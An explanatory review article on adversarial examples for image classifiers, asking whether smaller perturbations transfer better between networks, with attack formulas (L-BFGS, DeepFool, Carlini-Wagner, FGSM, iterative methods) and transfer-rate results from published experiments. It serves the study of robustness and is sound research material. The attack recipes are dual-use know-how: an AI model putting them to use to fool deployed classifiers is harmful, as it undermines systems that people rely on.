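# Do adversarial examples with smaller perturbations transfer better between neural networks?

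## What is an adversarial example, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns each picture one label, such as "whale" or "turtle", from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier assigns it a wrong label. The difference between the altered picture and the original is called the perturbation, and it is often too faint for a person to see. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example". In one of the paper's tests, AlexNet, a network trained on photographs, recognised a series of pictures correctly but labelled the altered versions "ostrich".

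To build such a picture, an attacker usually needs to look inside a model. Most attacks use the gradient, which lists, for each pixel value, how fast the model's error would rise if that value increased slightly. The attacker uses the gradients of one model, called the source model, to alter the picture, then tries it on another, called the target model. If the picture fools both, it transfers. Szegedy and colleagues found that many of their examples transferred. Transfer matters for security because it lets an attacker fool a model without knowing its architecture, parameters or training data (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*).

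Experiments on whether small perturbations transfer better than large ones use several measures of size and several of transfer, so two studies can reach different conclusions simply because they use different measures.

### Pictures as points, and the distance to a boundary

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, each usually a whole number from 0 to 255. That makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. A perturbation is then a step from one point to another, with a direction and a length.

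The classifier gives every point in this space a label, so it divides the space into regions. The surface where the label changes is the decision boundary, and the distance from a picture to that surface is the picture's margin. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines the adversarial perturbation as the smallest one that changes the label, and uses its length, which is the margin, to measure how robust the classifier is at that picture. Most other researchers call any small perturbation that changes the label adversarial.

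Two networks trained differently have different decision boundaries, so the same picture can be close to one network's boundary and far from the other's. An adversarial example transfers when the altered picture is on the wrong side of both boundaries.

### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Write δ for the perturbation, δᵢ for the change to the i-th pixel value and N for the number of pixel values. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length of the step:

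$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2+\dots+\delta_N^2}$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, whatever happens to the rest:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

The root mean square deviation, or RMSD, is the L2 norm divided by √N. It gives a kind of average change per pixel value.

A perturbation that changes all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture by 2 has an L2 norm of 2 × √150,528, or about 776. A second perturbation that changes only 1% of the values, about 1,505 of them, by 20 has an L2 norm of 20 × √1,505, which is also about 776. Both have an RMSD of 2. But their L-infinity norms are 2 and 20, so the second perturbation is ten times as large by that measure.

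Unlike the L2 norm, the RMSD allows comparison between pictures of different sizes. The handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard test collection, have 784 values each, so a change of 2 everywhere has an L2 norm of 56, compared with 776 in the photograph. Szegedy and colleagues reported the RMSD in their early work, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) reported it in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) uses the same quantity under the name distortion.

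Reported distortion sizes also depend on the pixel scale, which runs from 0 to 255 in some papers and from 0 to 1 in others. The ostrich pictures had an average distortion of about 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1, or 1.7 steps out of 255. Fooling the same group's MNIST networks took a distortion of about 0.06, or 15 steps.

None of these numbers exactly matches human perception. Carlini and Wagner (2016) make this point in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and decline to say which is best. A "smaller" perturbation is therefore smaller in a stated norm, but not necessarily less visible to people.

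### Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation

*AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, sorts these attacks into two families. A minimum-distance attack looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the model get the label wrong. A fixed-budget attack increases the model's error as much as it can while keeping the perturbation within a given size.

The condition "the label is wrong" is hard to use directly in a minimum-distance attack, because the label changes abruptly at the decision boundary and so has no useful gradient. The well-known minimum-distance attacks differ mainly in how they work around this problem.

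Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label *l* in advance and looked for the closest picture that the network would give this label. They replaced the hard condition with a penalty and minimised

$$c\,\|\delta\|+\mathrm{loss}(x+\delta,\,l)$$

while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. The loss is low when the network assigns label *l* with confidence. The constant *c* sets how much distance costs: with a high *c* the picture hardly moves and may keep its old label, and with a low *c* it moves further than it needs to. The attack therefore solves the problem for many values of *c* and keeps the closest picture that succeeds. It goes by the name of its optimisation routine, L-BFGS. For a neural network the answer is only an approximation, since the loss has many separate valleys and the routine may settle in the wrong one.

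DeepFool, the attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, needs no chosen label and no constant. Take a classifier with two labels that outputs a single number *f(x)* and chooses the label by whether that number is positive or negative. The boundary is where *f* equals zero. If *f* were linear, the shortest way there would run straight along the gradient, and one formula would give the whole step:

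$$r=-\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x)$$

As a toy example with two pixel values, let *f(x)* = 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b, and take a picture where *f* equals 10. The gradient is (3, 4), with length 5, so the margin is 10/5 = 2. The formula gives the step (−1.2, −1.6), which has length 2 and reduces *f* to zero.

Real networks are not linear. DeepFool therefore takes the step, computes a new gradient at the new point, and repeats until the label changes. With more than two labels it estimates the distance to the boundary of each rival label *k* and heads for the nearest. If *k₀* is the original label and *l* the nearest rival, the step is

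$$r=\frac{|f_l(x)-f_{k_0}(x)|}{\|\nabla f_l(x)-\nabla f_{k_0}(x)\|_2^2}\,\big(\nabla f_l(x)-\nabla f_{k_0}(x)\big)$$

These steps tend to end on the boundary, so the attack lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to push the picture across. A DeepFool example therefore lies barely on the wrong side of the source model's boundary, by design. The procedure is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, though in the DeepFool paper's tests its perturbations were slightly smaller than those from L-BFGS.

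Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty idea with a better penalty. Their attack works on the logits, the raw scores *Z* that a network computes for each class before it turns them into probabilities. For a chosen wrong class *t* it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot g(x+\delta),\qquad g(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\;-\kappa\Big)$$

Here κ (kappa) is the confidence parameter. Suppose class *t* has a score of 9 and the best other class has 7. With κ = 0, the penalty *g* is already at its minimum of zero, so only the distance term still affects the optimisation. With κ = 5, the penalty is −2 and keeps falling as the gap widens, until it reaches −5 when the wrong class *t* leads by 5. Raising κ never makes the smallest sufficient perturbation smaller, and usually makes it larger. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 for their main tests. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern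 Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the misclassification is then weak, and a slight further change to the picture may undo it.

These perturbations can be extremely small. On Inception v3, a network that takes 299 by 299 pixel images, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack needed an average L2 norm of 0.32 to produce any wrong label, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Changing one pixel value in forty by 1/255 gives a perturbation of about the same norm. Rounding matters at this size because an image file stores pixel values only in whole steps of 1/255. Carlini and Wagner rounded their images before counting a success and, where rounding had spoiled the attack, repaired them by changing one pixel value at a time.

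### Attacks with a fixed budget

In a fixed-budget attack, the attacker limits the perturbation's size to a budget ε (epsilon) and looks for the perturbation within that budget that raises the model's loss the most. The loss, written *J(x, y)*, is what training reduces, and it is high when the model assigns little probability to the true label *y*.

The simplest attack of this kind is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed:

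$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_xJ(x,y)\big)$$

The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry and keeps only its sign, +1 or −1. Every pixel value therefore moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Computing this perturbation requires only one gradient computation.

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the formula from a linear model, which multiplies each of its *n* inputs by a weight and adds the products. If every input changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average magnitude *m*, the sum grows by εmn. Doubling the number of inputs doubles this effect without changing the L-infinity norm, so with many thousands of inputs, changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the sum. Random noise of the same magnitude has no effect on average, because its positive and negative contributions cancel.

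For a linear model, FGSM is the best possible attack under an L-infinity budget, while DeepFool finds the smallest perturbation in L2 norm. In the toy classifier, FGSM brings 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b down from 10 to zero by lowering both values by 10/7, or about 1.43. This perturbation has an L-infinity norm of 1.43 and an L2 norm of 2.02, compared with 1.6 and 2 for DeepFool's.

On real networks the difference in L2 norm is much greater. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the picture's L2 norm, and FGSM's averaged 4.7%. Part of that gap arises because they used one FGSM perturbation size for all pictures, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them, while DeepFool fitted its perturbation to each picture. The rest arises because FGSM takes a single step based on the gradient at the original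 picture, and the gradient may be different a short distance away.

The fast gradient method leaves out the sign. It moves along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_xJ(x,y)}{\|\nabla_xJ(x,y)\|_2}$$

The fast gradient method changes pixel values with a large gradient a lot and the others hardly at all. It also uses ε differently from FGSM. In FGSM, an ε of 16 changes every pixel value by 16, which gives an RMSD of 16. In the fast gradient method, an ε of 16 is the L2 norm of the entire perturbation, which over 150,528 values gives an RMSD of 0.04. Comparisons of the two attacks therefore have to match RMSD or L2 norm, as Liu and colleagues did, not ε.

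The basic iterative method applies FGSM many times over with a small step α. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, write it as

$$x_0=x,\qquad x_{j+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_j+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_xJ(x_j,y)\big)\big\}$$

where the clipping pulls any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from its original back to that limit. They used steps of 1 on the scale from 0 to 255, and for a budget of 16 their rule gives 20 steps. Since the attack computes a new gradient each time, it can follow a curved path that FGSM would miss. A pixel value may go up in some steps and down in others and finish well inside the limit. FGSM always goes to the limit. At the same budget the iterative perturbation is therefore usually the shorter one in L2 norm, and the two are not quite the same size even when a table lists them under one ε.

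All of these attacks have targeted versions, in which the attacker chooses which wrong label the model should give. The targeted version of FGSM, for instance, uses the loss for the chosen label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Kurakin and colleagues also used an iterative attack that targets the label to which the source model assigns the lowest probability, and it fooled the source model in more than 99% of cases.

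An attack's name does not always show which family it belongs to, so an experiment with "the Carlini-Wagner attack" is evidence about minimum-distance attacks only if the attack did minimise distance. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, used a Carlini-Wagner loss with κ = 1 inside a fixed L-infinity budget of 8/255. Liu and colleagues included a distance penalty in their objective but set its weight to zero, so only the learning rate controlled how far the picture moved. Carlini and Wagner, for their comparisons, ran FGSM with many budgets on each picture and kept the smallest that worked, which turns FGSM into a rough minimum-distance attack.

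### Counting transfers

If *P* examples fool the source model and *Q* of those also fool the target, the transfer rate is *Q/P*. The target error rate is the share of all altered pictures that the target mislabels, whether or not they fool the source.

Kurakin and colleagues reported both the transfer rate and the target error rate for the same experiments, and the two can differ widely. In one experiment, they altered 1,000 photographs with the least-likely-label attack at a budget of 16, using an Inception v3 network as the source. The target was a second Inception v3 that differed only in its random starting weights and the order of its training pictures. The transfer rate was 13%, and the target error rate was 32%.

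Most of the difference comes from photographs that the networks mislabel even without an attack. Inception v3 mislabels about 22% of unaltered photographs, so the source network had roughly 780 of the 1,000 pictures right before the attack, which then fooled it on practically all of them. The target mislabelled 13% of those 780, or about 100. It mislabelled about 320 altered pictures in total, so some 220 of its errors must be on pictures that the source had already got wrong. With no perturbation at all, the target's error rate would have been about 22%.

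The transfer rate also has a weakness, because *P* depends on the attack. At the same budget, FGSM raised the source network's error rate to 65%, including the pictures it already misclassified before the attack, while the least-likely-label attack raised it to 100%. FGSM's transfer rate is therefore calculated from fewer pictures, and probably from ones that are easier to fool any network with. The choice of measure can change which attack appears to transfer better.

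Papers use the names of these measures inconsistently. Gu and colleagues define "fooling rate" in their list of terms as the percentage of images the target misclassifies, but a page later they define it as *Q/P*. Liu and colleagues report "accuracy", the share of altered pictures that the target still labels correctly, so an accuracy of 19% is a target error rate of 81%. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, uses "attack success rate" for the target error rate over the whole set of adversarial examples.

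Targeted transfer is a stricter test because the target model must give the altered picture the specific wrong label that the attacker chose. If the attacker wants a picture of a dog labelled "ambulance" and the target model labels it "cat", the example has transferred, but not in the targeted sense. Liu and colleagues call the share of examples that pass this test the matching rate.

Whichever measure a study uses, it should count only pictures that both models label correctly before the attack. If the target already mislabels a picture, the attack looks like a successful transfer although the perturbation did not cause the error. If the source already mislabels it, the smallest perturbation that "fools" the source is zero. Carlini and Wagner note that for a classifier with 80% accuracy, an attack that accepts any wrong label needs no change in 20% of cases. Such pictures would lower the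 average size of minimum-distance perturbations but not of fixed-budget ones. *TREND* (2020), a study of how to combine networks into robust ensembles, also observes that the accuracy of both source and target affects how many examples transfer.

Papers also differ in which images they count. Liu and colleagues kept 100 photographs that all five of their networks labelled correctly. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) starts with the pictures that both classifiers get right and measures "transferability" as the share that the target misclassifies after the attack, whether or not the attack fooled the source. Mamede and colleagues require only that the target was right beforehand, to separate the failures that the attack caused from the detector's existing ones.

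Pictures that every network in a study labels correctly are probably easier than average, with larger margins across the networks, so a transfer rate measured only on them may be too low for pictures in general. This matters less when comparing how well two attacks transfer, provided both start from the same pictures.

Another way to measure transfer is to find how large a perturbation must be before it transfers. Liu and colleagues fixed a direction, such as the sign of the source model's gradient, and lengthened the perturbation in small increments until the image fooled both models. They call the result the minimal transferable RMSD. They searched step by step because an example can transfer at one length, fail at a greater length, and transfer again at a still greater one.

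## What does the hypothesis say, and why might it be true?

"Smaller perturbations transfer better" can mean three different things. An experiment that supports one of them may refute another.

According to the size claim, if the attack, picture, source model and target model are fixed, an adversarial example transfers better when its perturbation is smaller. The claim covers only perturbations that fool the source model, since a perturbation of zero fools neither model. To test it, a researcher runs the same attack on the same pictures at several perturbation budgets and measures the transfer rate at each. If the rate rises with the budget, the claim is false. The attack fools the source model on more pictures at larger budgets, so a fair test includes only the pictures on which it worked at the smallest budget.

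The method claim is that a minimum-distance attack, such as L-BFGS or DeepFool, produces examples that transfer better than those from one large FGSM step. If FGSM's examples transfer more often when each attack uses its usual perturbation size, the claim fails, but the result doesn't show whether the direction or the size of FGSM's perturbations is responsible. Scaling up the minimum-distance perturbations to the same RMSD as FGSM's removes the difference in size. If FGSM's examples still transfer at least as often, the minimum-distance direction has no advantage either.

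The selection claim is that an attacker who uses pictures and source models that need smaller perturbations will get adversarial examples that transfer better. To test this for pictures, a researcher would find the smallest perturbation that fools the source model on each of many pictures, then count how many target models each resulting example fools. The claim fails for pictures if perturbation size and transfer are unrelated, or if examples made from pictures that need larger perturbations transfer better. The same test works for source models, though the result could differ.

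The selection claim can be true even if the size claim is false. Suppose that easy pictures need a perturbation of 1 unit and transfer 30% of the time, while hard pictures need 4 units and transfer 10% of the time. Suppose also that doubling the perturbation raises these rates to 50% and 20%. The pictures that need smaller perturbations then transfer better, but a larger perturbation improves transfer for both groups. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports a mild correlation between how little perturbation a picture needs and how many models its examples fool. That correlation is evidence about the selection claim but doesn't settle the size claim.

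### The first transfer experiments

Szegedy and colleagues ran the first transfer experiments, using L-BFGS on MNIST digits. They trained six classifiers. Three were linear and differed only in weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. Two were networks with two hidden layers, one with 100 units per layer and the other with 200. The last put a linear classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input.

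For each classifier, they altered training digits until it got all of them wrong, then tested the other five classifiers on the altered digits. The table shows the target error rates in percent and the distortion (RMSD) on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of the perturbation | Distortion | Linear, decay 0.0001 | Linear, decay 0.01 | Linear, decay 1 | 100-100 network | 200-200 network | Autoencoder |
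|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, decay 0.0001 | 0.062 | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Linear, decay 0.01 | 0.1 | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 |
| Linear, decay 1 | 0.14 | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 |
| 100-100 network | 0.058 | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 |
| 200-200 network | 0.065 | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |
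| Random noise | 0.1 | 5.0 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Some of these errors have nothing to do with the attack. The linear classifier with decay 1 mislabels 21.2% of its unaltered training digits, so most of the entries in its column show little or no transfer. The two networks with hidden layers make no mistakes on unaltered training digits, so their columns show transfer most clearly. Examples from the linear classifier with the weakest decay caused error rates of 2% and 3.9% in these two networks, while examples from the one with the strongest decay caused 48.1% and 47%.

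The strong-decay classifier also needed the largest perturbations, which is evidence against the selection claim for source models. But Szegedy and colleagues left each perturbation in this experiment at the size its source model required, so the effect of the source cannot be separated from the effect of size in the table. The pattern is also irregular, since the autoencoder needed larger perturbations than the 200-200 network but its examples fooled the 100-100 network half as often.

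They did rescale the perturbations in a second experiment. They split the 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second. A and C each had two hidden layers of 100 units, while B had hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. This time they altered test digits. They measured transfer first with the perturbations that L-BFGS had found, at a distortion of about 0.06, and then with the same perturbations scaled up to a distortion of 0.1.

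| Source → target | Target error rate at about 0.06 | Target error rate at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | 26.2% | 98% |
| A → C | 5.9% | 43% |
| B → A | 6.25% | 96% |
| B → C | 5.1% | 22% |
| C → A | 8.2% | 27% |
| C → B | 8.2% | 50% |

In all six pairs, the longer perturbation fooled the target far more often. Random noise at a distortion of 0.1 caused an error rate below 3%, so the extra transfer came from the perturbation's direction, which the rescaling did not change. This contradicts the size claim, though only for three small networks and handwritten digits. It also qualifies the paper's better-known conclusion that adversarial examples transfer even between networks with no training data in common. At their original size, the perturbations transferred between such networks in only 5% to 8% of cases, and the networks mislabel about 2% of test digits without an attack.

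### The linear explanation of transfer

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples fill broad regions of the input space, so a perturbation only needs to point roughly along the gradient and be long enough. When they varied the length of an FGSM perturbation, they found adversarial examples in unbroken stretches. An earlier guess was that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets scattered through the input space, much as the rational numbers are scattered among the reals. That would make transfer puzzling, because two networks would be unlikely to share the same pockets.

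Goodfellow and colleagues then explained why different models share these regions. In a linear model, the gradient is the weight vector, the list of weights on the pixel values. Models that learn the same task well end up with similar weights, even when they train on different subsets of the data. They proposed that neural networks all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. If so, a perturbation that lines up with one network's weights would also line up with another's.

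The toy classifier from the DeepFool example shows how this works. It computed 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b, which equalled 10 for the picture, and the shortest step to its boundary was (−1.2, −1.6). Take a second classifier that computes 4x₁ + 3x₂ + b′ and also gives 10. The same step lowers its score by

$$4\times1.2+3\times1.6=9.6$$

which leaves 0.4, so the picture stays just on the correct side. A step 5% longer lowers the score by 10.08, and the example transfers. If models really were linear and similar, a longer step in the same direction could only help. The linear explanation therefore accounts for transfer but predicts the opposite of the size claim.

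Goodfellow and colleagues tested their idea by making FGSM examples on a deep maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums. They gave these examples to a linear softmax classifier and to a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only near particular points and is far from linear. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they gave the same digit 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. The gap fits their explanation, but 54.3% is still well above the roughly 11% expected if the RBF network's errors had been random among the nine wrong digits. They attributed this to a linear component in the RBF network's behaviour, though they did not claim that linearity explains every transfer. Another possibility is that some digits are more alike than others, so any model would tend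 to confuse them.

The explanation fits networks trained on photographs less well. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, studied three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If the networks were linear, a perturbation would change the score by the same amount whatever picture it was added to, but they found that it did not. The networks behaved roughly linearly only for small changes, and only where the picture showed an object that the network recognised. Liu and colleagues went further and concluded that the shared-weights explanation does not hold for ImageNet models.

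More recent work attributes the shared weakness to how networks represent concepts internally. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Changing the input along one concept's direction then disturbs others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) showed in synthetic settings that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable. It also found that models trained on similar data develop similar patterns of interference, which would explain transfer without requiring the models to be linear. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that in toy models, changing the amount of superposition changes robustness, and changing robustness changes the amount of superposition. For ResNet18,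 a standard image classifier, the paper tests only the second effect, since no method yet controls superposition in real models.

### How the two kinds of attack came to be compared

The contrast between minimum-distance attacks and gradient-sign steps grew out of these first two papers. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seeds, and averaged their outputs. This ensemble misclassified 87.9% of FGSM examples built on one member, against 91.1% of those built on all twelve. But the sign steps moved each pixel value by 0.25, about four times the distortion of the L-BFGS examples, and the networks were different too, so the high error rate doesn't by itself show that sign steps transfer better than minimal perturbations.

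Luo and colleagues tested L-BFGS and FGSM attacks on the same ImageNet networks. Perturbations that were at most slightly visible cut a network's accuracy to between 10% and 20% when they were built on that network, but left it at 40% to 60% even in the worst case when they were built on another. They measured L-BFGS by the average change per pixel and FGSM by the largest change to any pixel, because each attack looks better in its own norm, so their results can't be used to rank the two attacks.

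Later comparisons gave different results. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, found that sign steps transferred more often than steps along the raw gradient when each step was no longer than necessary. Liu and colleagues found that sign steps transferred worse than the alternatives when all had about the same RMSD. Kurakin and colleagues reported that some kinds of adversarial example transfer better than others. The hypothesis that smaller perturbations transfer better is a conjecture that these comparisons suggest. None of the papers proposes it, and it has no particular author.

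### Reasons to expect small perturbations to transfer better

The smallest perturbation that fools a model might isolate a weakness that many models share. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) suggests that such perturbations move an image towards another class in a meaningful way, but too slightly for people to notice, and that other models respond to the same change. If that is right, anything beyond the minimum is noise to other models. The argument is stronger for the claim that images needing only small perturbations produce more transferable examples than for the claim that shrinking a perturbation makes it transfer better. A handwritten 4 that already looks a bit like a 9 probably lies near every model's boundary between the two, so it needs little change and the change transfers. A larger change to the same digit wouldn't necessarily transfer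 less.

The other argument is that a sign step wastes much of its length on pixel values that hardly affect the loss. For a linear model with weights *w* and *N* pixel values, we can compare a sign step with a step of equal L2 norm along the weights. The sign step achieves this fraction of the other's effect:

$$\frac{\sum_i|w_i|}{\sqrt N\,\|w\|_2}$$

If the weights follow a bell curve around zero, the fraction is about 0.8. If 1% of the pixel values share all the weight equally, it is 0.1. Real photographs may be closer to the second case than one would think. Luo and colleagues found that L-BFGS perturbations concentrate on the object, while sign perturbations spread over the whole picture. The part of an L-BFGS perturbation that covered the object reduced AlexNet's accuracy nearly as much as the whole perturbation did. The background part alone reduced it by about 40 percentage points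 less.

This argument supports the method claim only when both perturbations have the same L2 norm. Rozsa and colleagues agreed that sign steps make unnecessarily large changes to unimportant pixels, but believed that these redundant changes make the examples transfer. Pixels that hardly matter to the source model may matter to the target.

### Reasons to expect them to transfer worse

A minimum-distance example lies just beyond the source model's boundary, so a target model whose boundary is slightly further away will still label it correctly, as the second toy classifier did. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) contrast such examples with "maximum-confidence" ones, which go as far into the wrong region as the perturbation budget allows. They used the latter in their transfer tests because they expected these to fool other models too. In *Towards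 Transferable Adversarial Perturbations with Minimum Norm*, Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2021) also attribute the weak transfer of minimum-norm attacks partly to the difference between the source's and the target's boundaries.

The smallest perturbation may also depend on an irregularity in the source model's decision boundary. An attack that searches for the nearest misclassified point will use any irregularity that brings the boundary closer to the input, and another model may not share it. According to *TREND*, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner examples with κ = 0 transfer poorly because they are low in confidence and tailored to one network. Fixed-budget attacks can have the same problem. Demontis and colleagues point out that an attack on a complex model may settle on a local maximum of the loss that disappears when the same kind of model is trained on different data.

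Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call examples that rely on such quirks "adversarial bugs". They distinguish these bugs from examples that change features of the data, which are patterns that help to predict the label and that other models are likely to use too. To separate the two kinds, they trained four more copies of the source network from different random seeds and measured how much the copies' average output changed when the picture changed. They ran a fixed-budget attack on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and kept the examples that fooled it. At a budget of 1/255, 64.3% of these examples changed the copies' average output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between pictures of the two classes. At 8/255, the share was 0.2%.

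The bugs are also fragile. Crawford and colleagues built examples designed not to transfer, then flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured them slightly at random. Even the source network then went back to the original label about 86% of the time. Ordinary examples from the same attack kept the attacker's label about 95% of the time.

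## Does the same attack transfer more often with a larger perturbation?

In experiments on photographs, a larger perturbation nearly always fools the target model more often when the attack, the pictures and both models stay the same. This strongly contradicts the size claim that a smaller perturbation transfers better, all else being equal. Some of the extra transfer is unsurprising, because a large enough change would ruin a picture for any model, so the experiments also have to show how much of it comes from that damage.

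### One attack at two sizes

Liu and colleagues used five networks trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 share an architecture and differ mainly in their number of layers, while VGG-16 and GoogLeNet each have a different one. Each network labels between 68% and 75% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, and all five correctly labelled the 100 photographs in the test.

Their optimisation attack starts from the original picture and adjusts it repeatedly to minimise

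$$-\log(1-p)$$

where *p* is the probability that the source model gives to the true label. This quantity is very large when the model is sure of the right answer, and it falls to zero as *p* does. The learning rate, which scales each adjustment, determines how far the picture moves. A learning rate of 0.125 produced perturbations with an average RMSD of 1.2 to 1.6 on the scale from 0 to 255, and a learning rate of 4 produced 22.5 to 23.8.

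The table shows the transfer rate in percent, first for the small perturbations and then for the large ones.

| Source model | to ResNet-152 | to ResNet-101 | to ResNet-50 | to VGG-16 | to GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | – | 14 → 87 | 13 → 82 | 7 → 81 | 4 → 89 |
| ResNet-101 | 16 → 81 | – | 7 → 79 | 5 → 79 | 0 → 88 |
| ResNet-50 | 10 → 77 | 9 → 80 | – | 9 → 79 | 3 → 82 |
| VGG-16 | 11 → 78 | 6 → 83 | 8 → 83 | – | 16 → 95 |
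| GoogLeNet | 6 → 61 | 3 → 62 | 2 → 66 | 9 → 81 | – |

At both sizes, all 100 examples fooled their source model, so every rate in the table covers the same 100 pictures. The target models labelled 84% to 100% of the examples correctly when the perturbations were small, but only 5% to 39% when they were large. Averaged over the 20 pairs, the transfer rate rises from 8% to 80%. The smallest gain, for transfer from GoogLeNet to ResNet-152, is 55 points, while chance variation in a sample of 100 pictures rarely moves a rate by more than ten points.

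The small perturbations had little effect on the target models. Liu and colleagues also measured how often the true label was still among a model's five most probable labels. It was in 98% to 100% of cases for the target models, compared with only 15% to 25% for the source models.

A higher learning rate also makes the attack take bigger steps, which may lead it in a different direction, so the table alone can't prove that the greater length increases transfer. Two other results make this likely. Liu and colleagues tried a version of the attack that penalises any perturbation shorter or longer than a set size, and in preliminary tests its large perturbations transferred about as well. When Szegedy and colleagues lengthened their MNIST perturbations without changing the direction, transfer rose in all six pairs of networks.

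### A sweep of budgets between two similar networks

Kurakin and colleagues varied the budget of three attacks: FGSM, the basic iterative method, and the iterative attack that aims for the least likely label. The source and target were again two separately trained copies of Inception v3. For all three attacks, the transfer rate rose with the budget.

A rise in the transfer rate could come from a change in its denominator, the number of examples that fool the source. Kurakin and colleagues checked this and found that between budgets of 8 and 16, the number of examples that fooled the source grew by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the target grew by more than 20%. The transfer rate therefore grew by a factor of at least 1.20/1.01, or about 1.19. FGSM's transfer rate at a budget of 16 was 56% or 58%, depending on which network was the source, so at a budget of 8 it was at most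 about 49%.

The denominator barely changes because these attacks do most of their damage to the source model at very small budgets. FGSM caused an error rate of 63% to 69% on its source network across budgets from 2 to 32. A similar one-step attack, aimed at the least likely label, left the source with an accuracy of 30.8% at a budget of 2, 27.2% at 4 and 8, and 29.5% at 16, so the largest budget worked slightly worse than 4 or 8. A larger perturbation gives an attacker almost no advantage against the source model here, but it does help against the target. An attacker who wants transfer but chooses a budget by its effect on the source model will therefore choose one that is too small.

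The target error rate followed the same pattern, so the result doesn't depend on which of the two measures one prefers.

### Lengthening a single perturbation

Averages like these don't show what happens to an individual picture. Liu and colleagues measured this with the minimal transferable RMSD, the size of the smallest perturbation along a fixed direction that fools both models. Suppose a picture starts to fool VGG-16 at an RMSD of 3 and ResNet-152 at 14. If it still fools VGG-16 at 14, its minimal transferable RMSD is 14.

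With VGG-16 as the source and ResNet-152 as the target, all 100 pictures had a transferable perturbation below an RMSD of 80.91 along the gradient, and below 86.56 along its sign. These lengths are about a third of the pixel scale, which makes the change obvious to a viewer. But at an RMSD of about 24, perturbations along VGG-16's gradient fooled ResNet-152 on 80 of the 100 pictures. The range extends to 81 because of the remaining 20.

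Liu and colleagues plotted the share of pictures whose minimal transferable RMSD lies below each value. This curve cannot fall, because it counts a picture from the first perturbation size that transfers, even if a larger one would fail. Larger perturbations do sometimes fail. For one picture, Liu and colleagues moved along VGG-16's gradient and recorded whether ResNet-152 gave the correct label at each distance. ResNet-152 was wrong after a small perturbation, correct after a larger one, and wrong again further out. They counted four separate ranges of distance where it was wrong.

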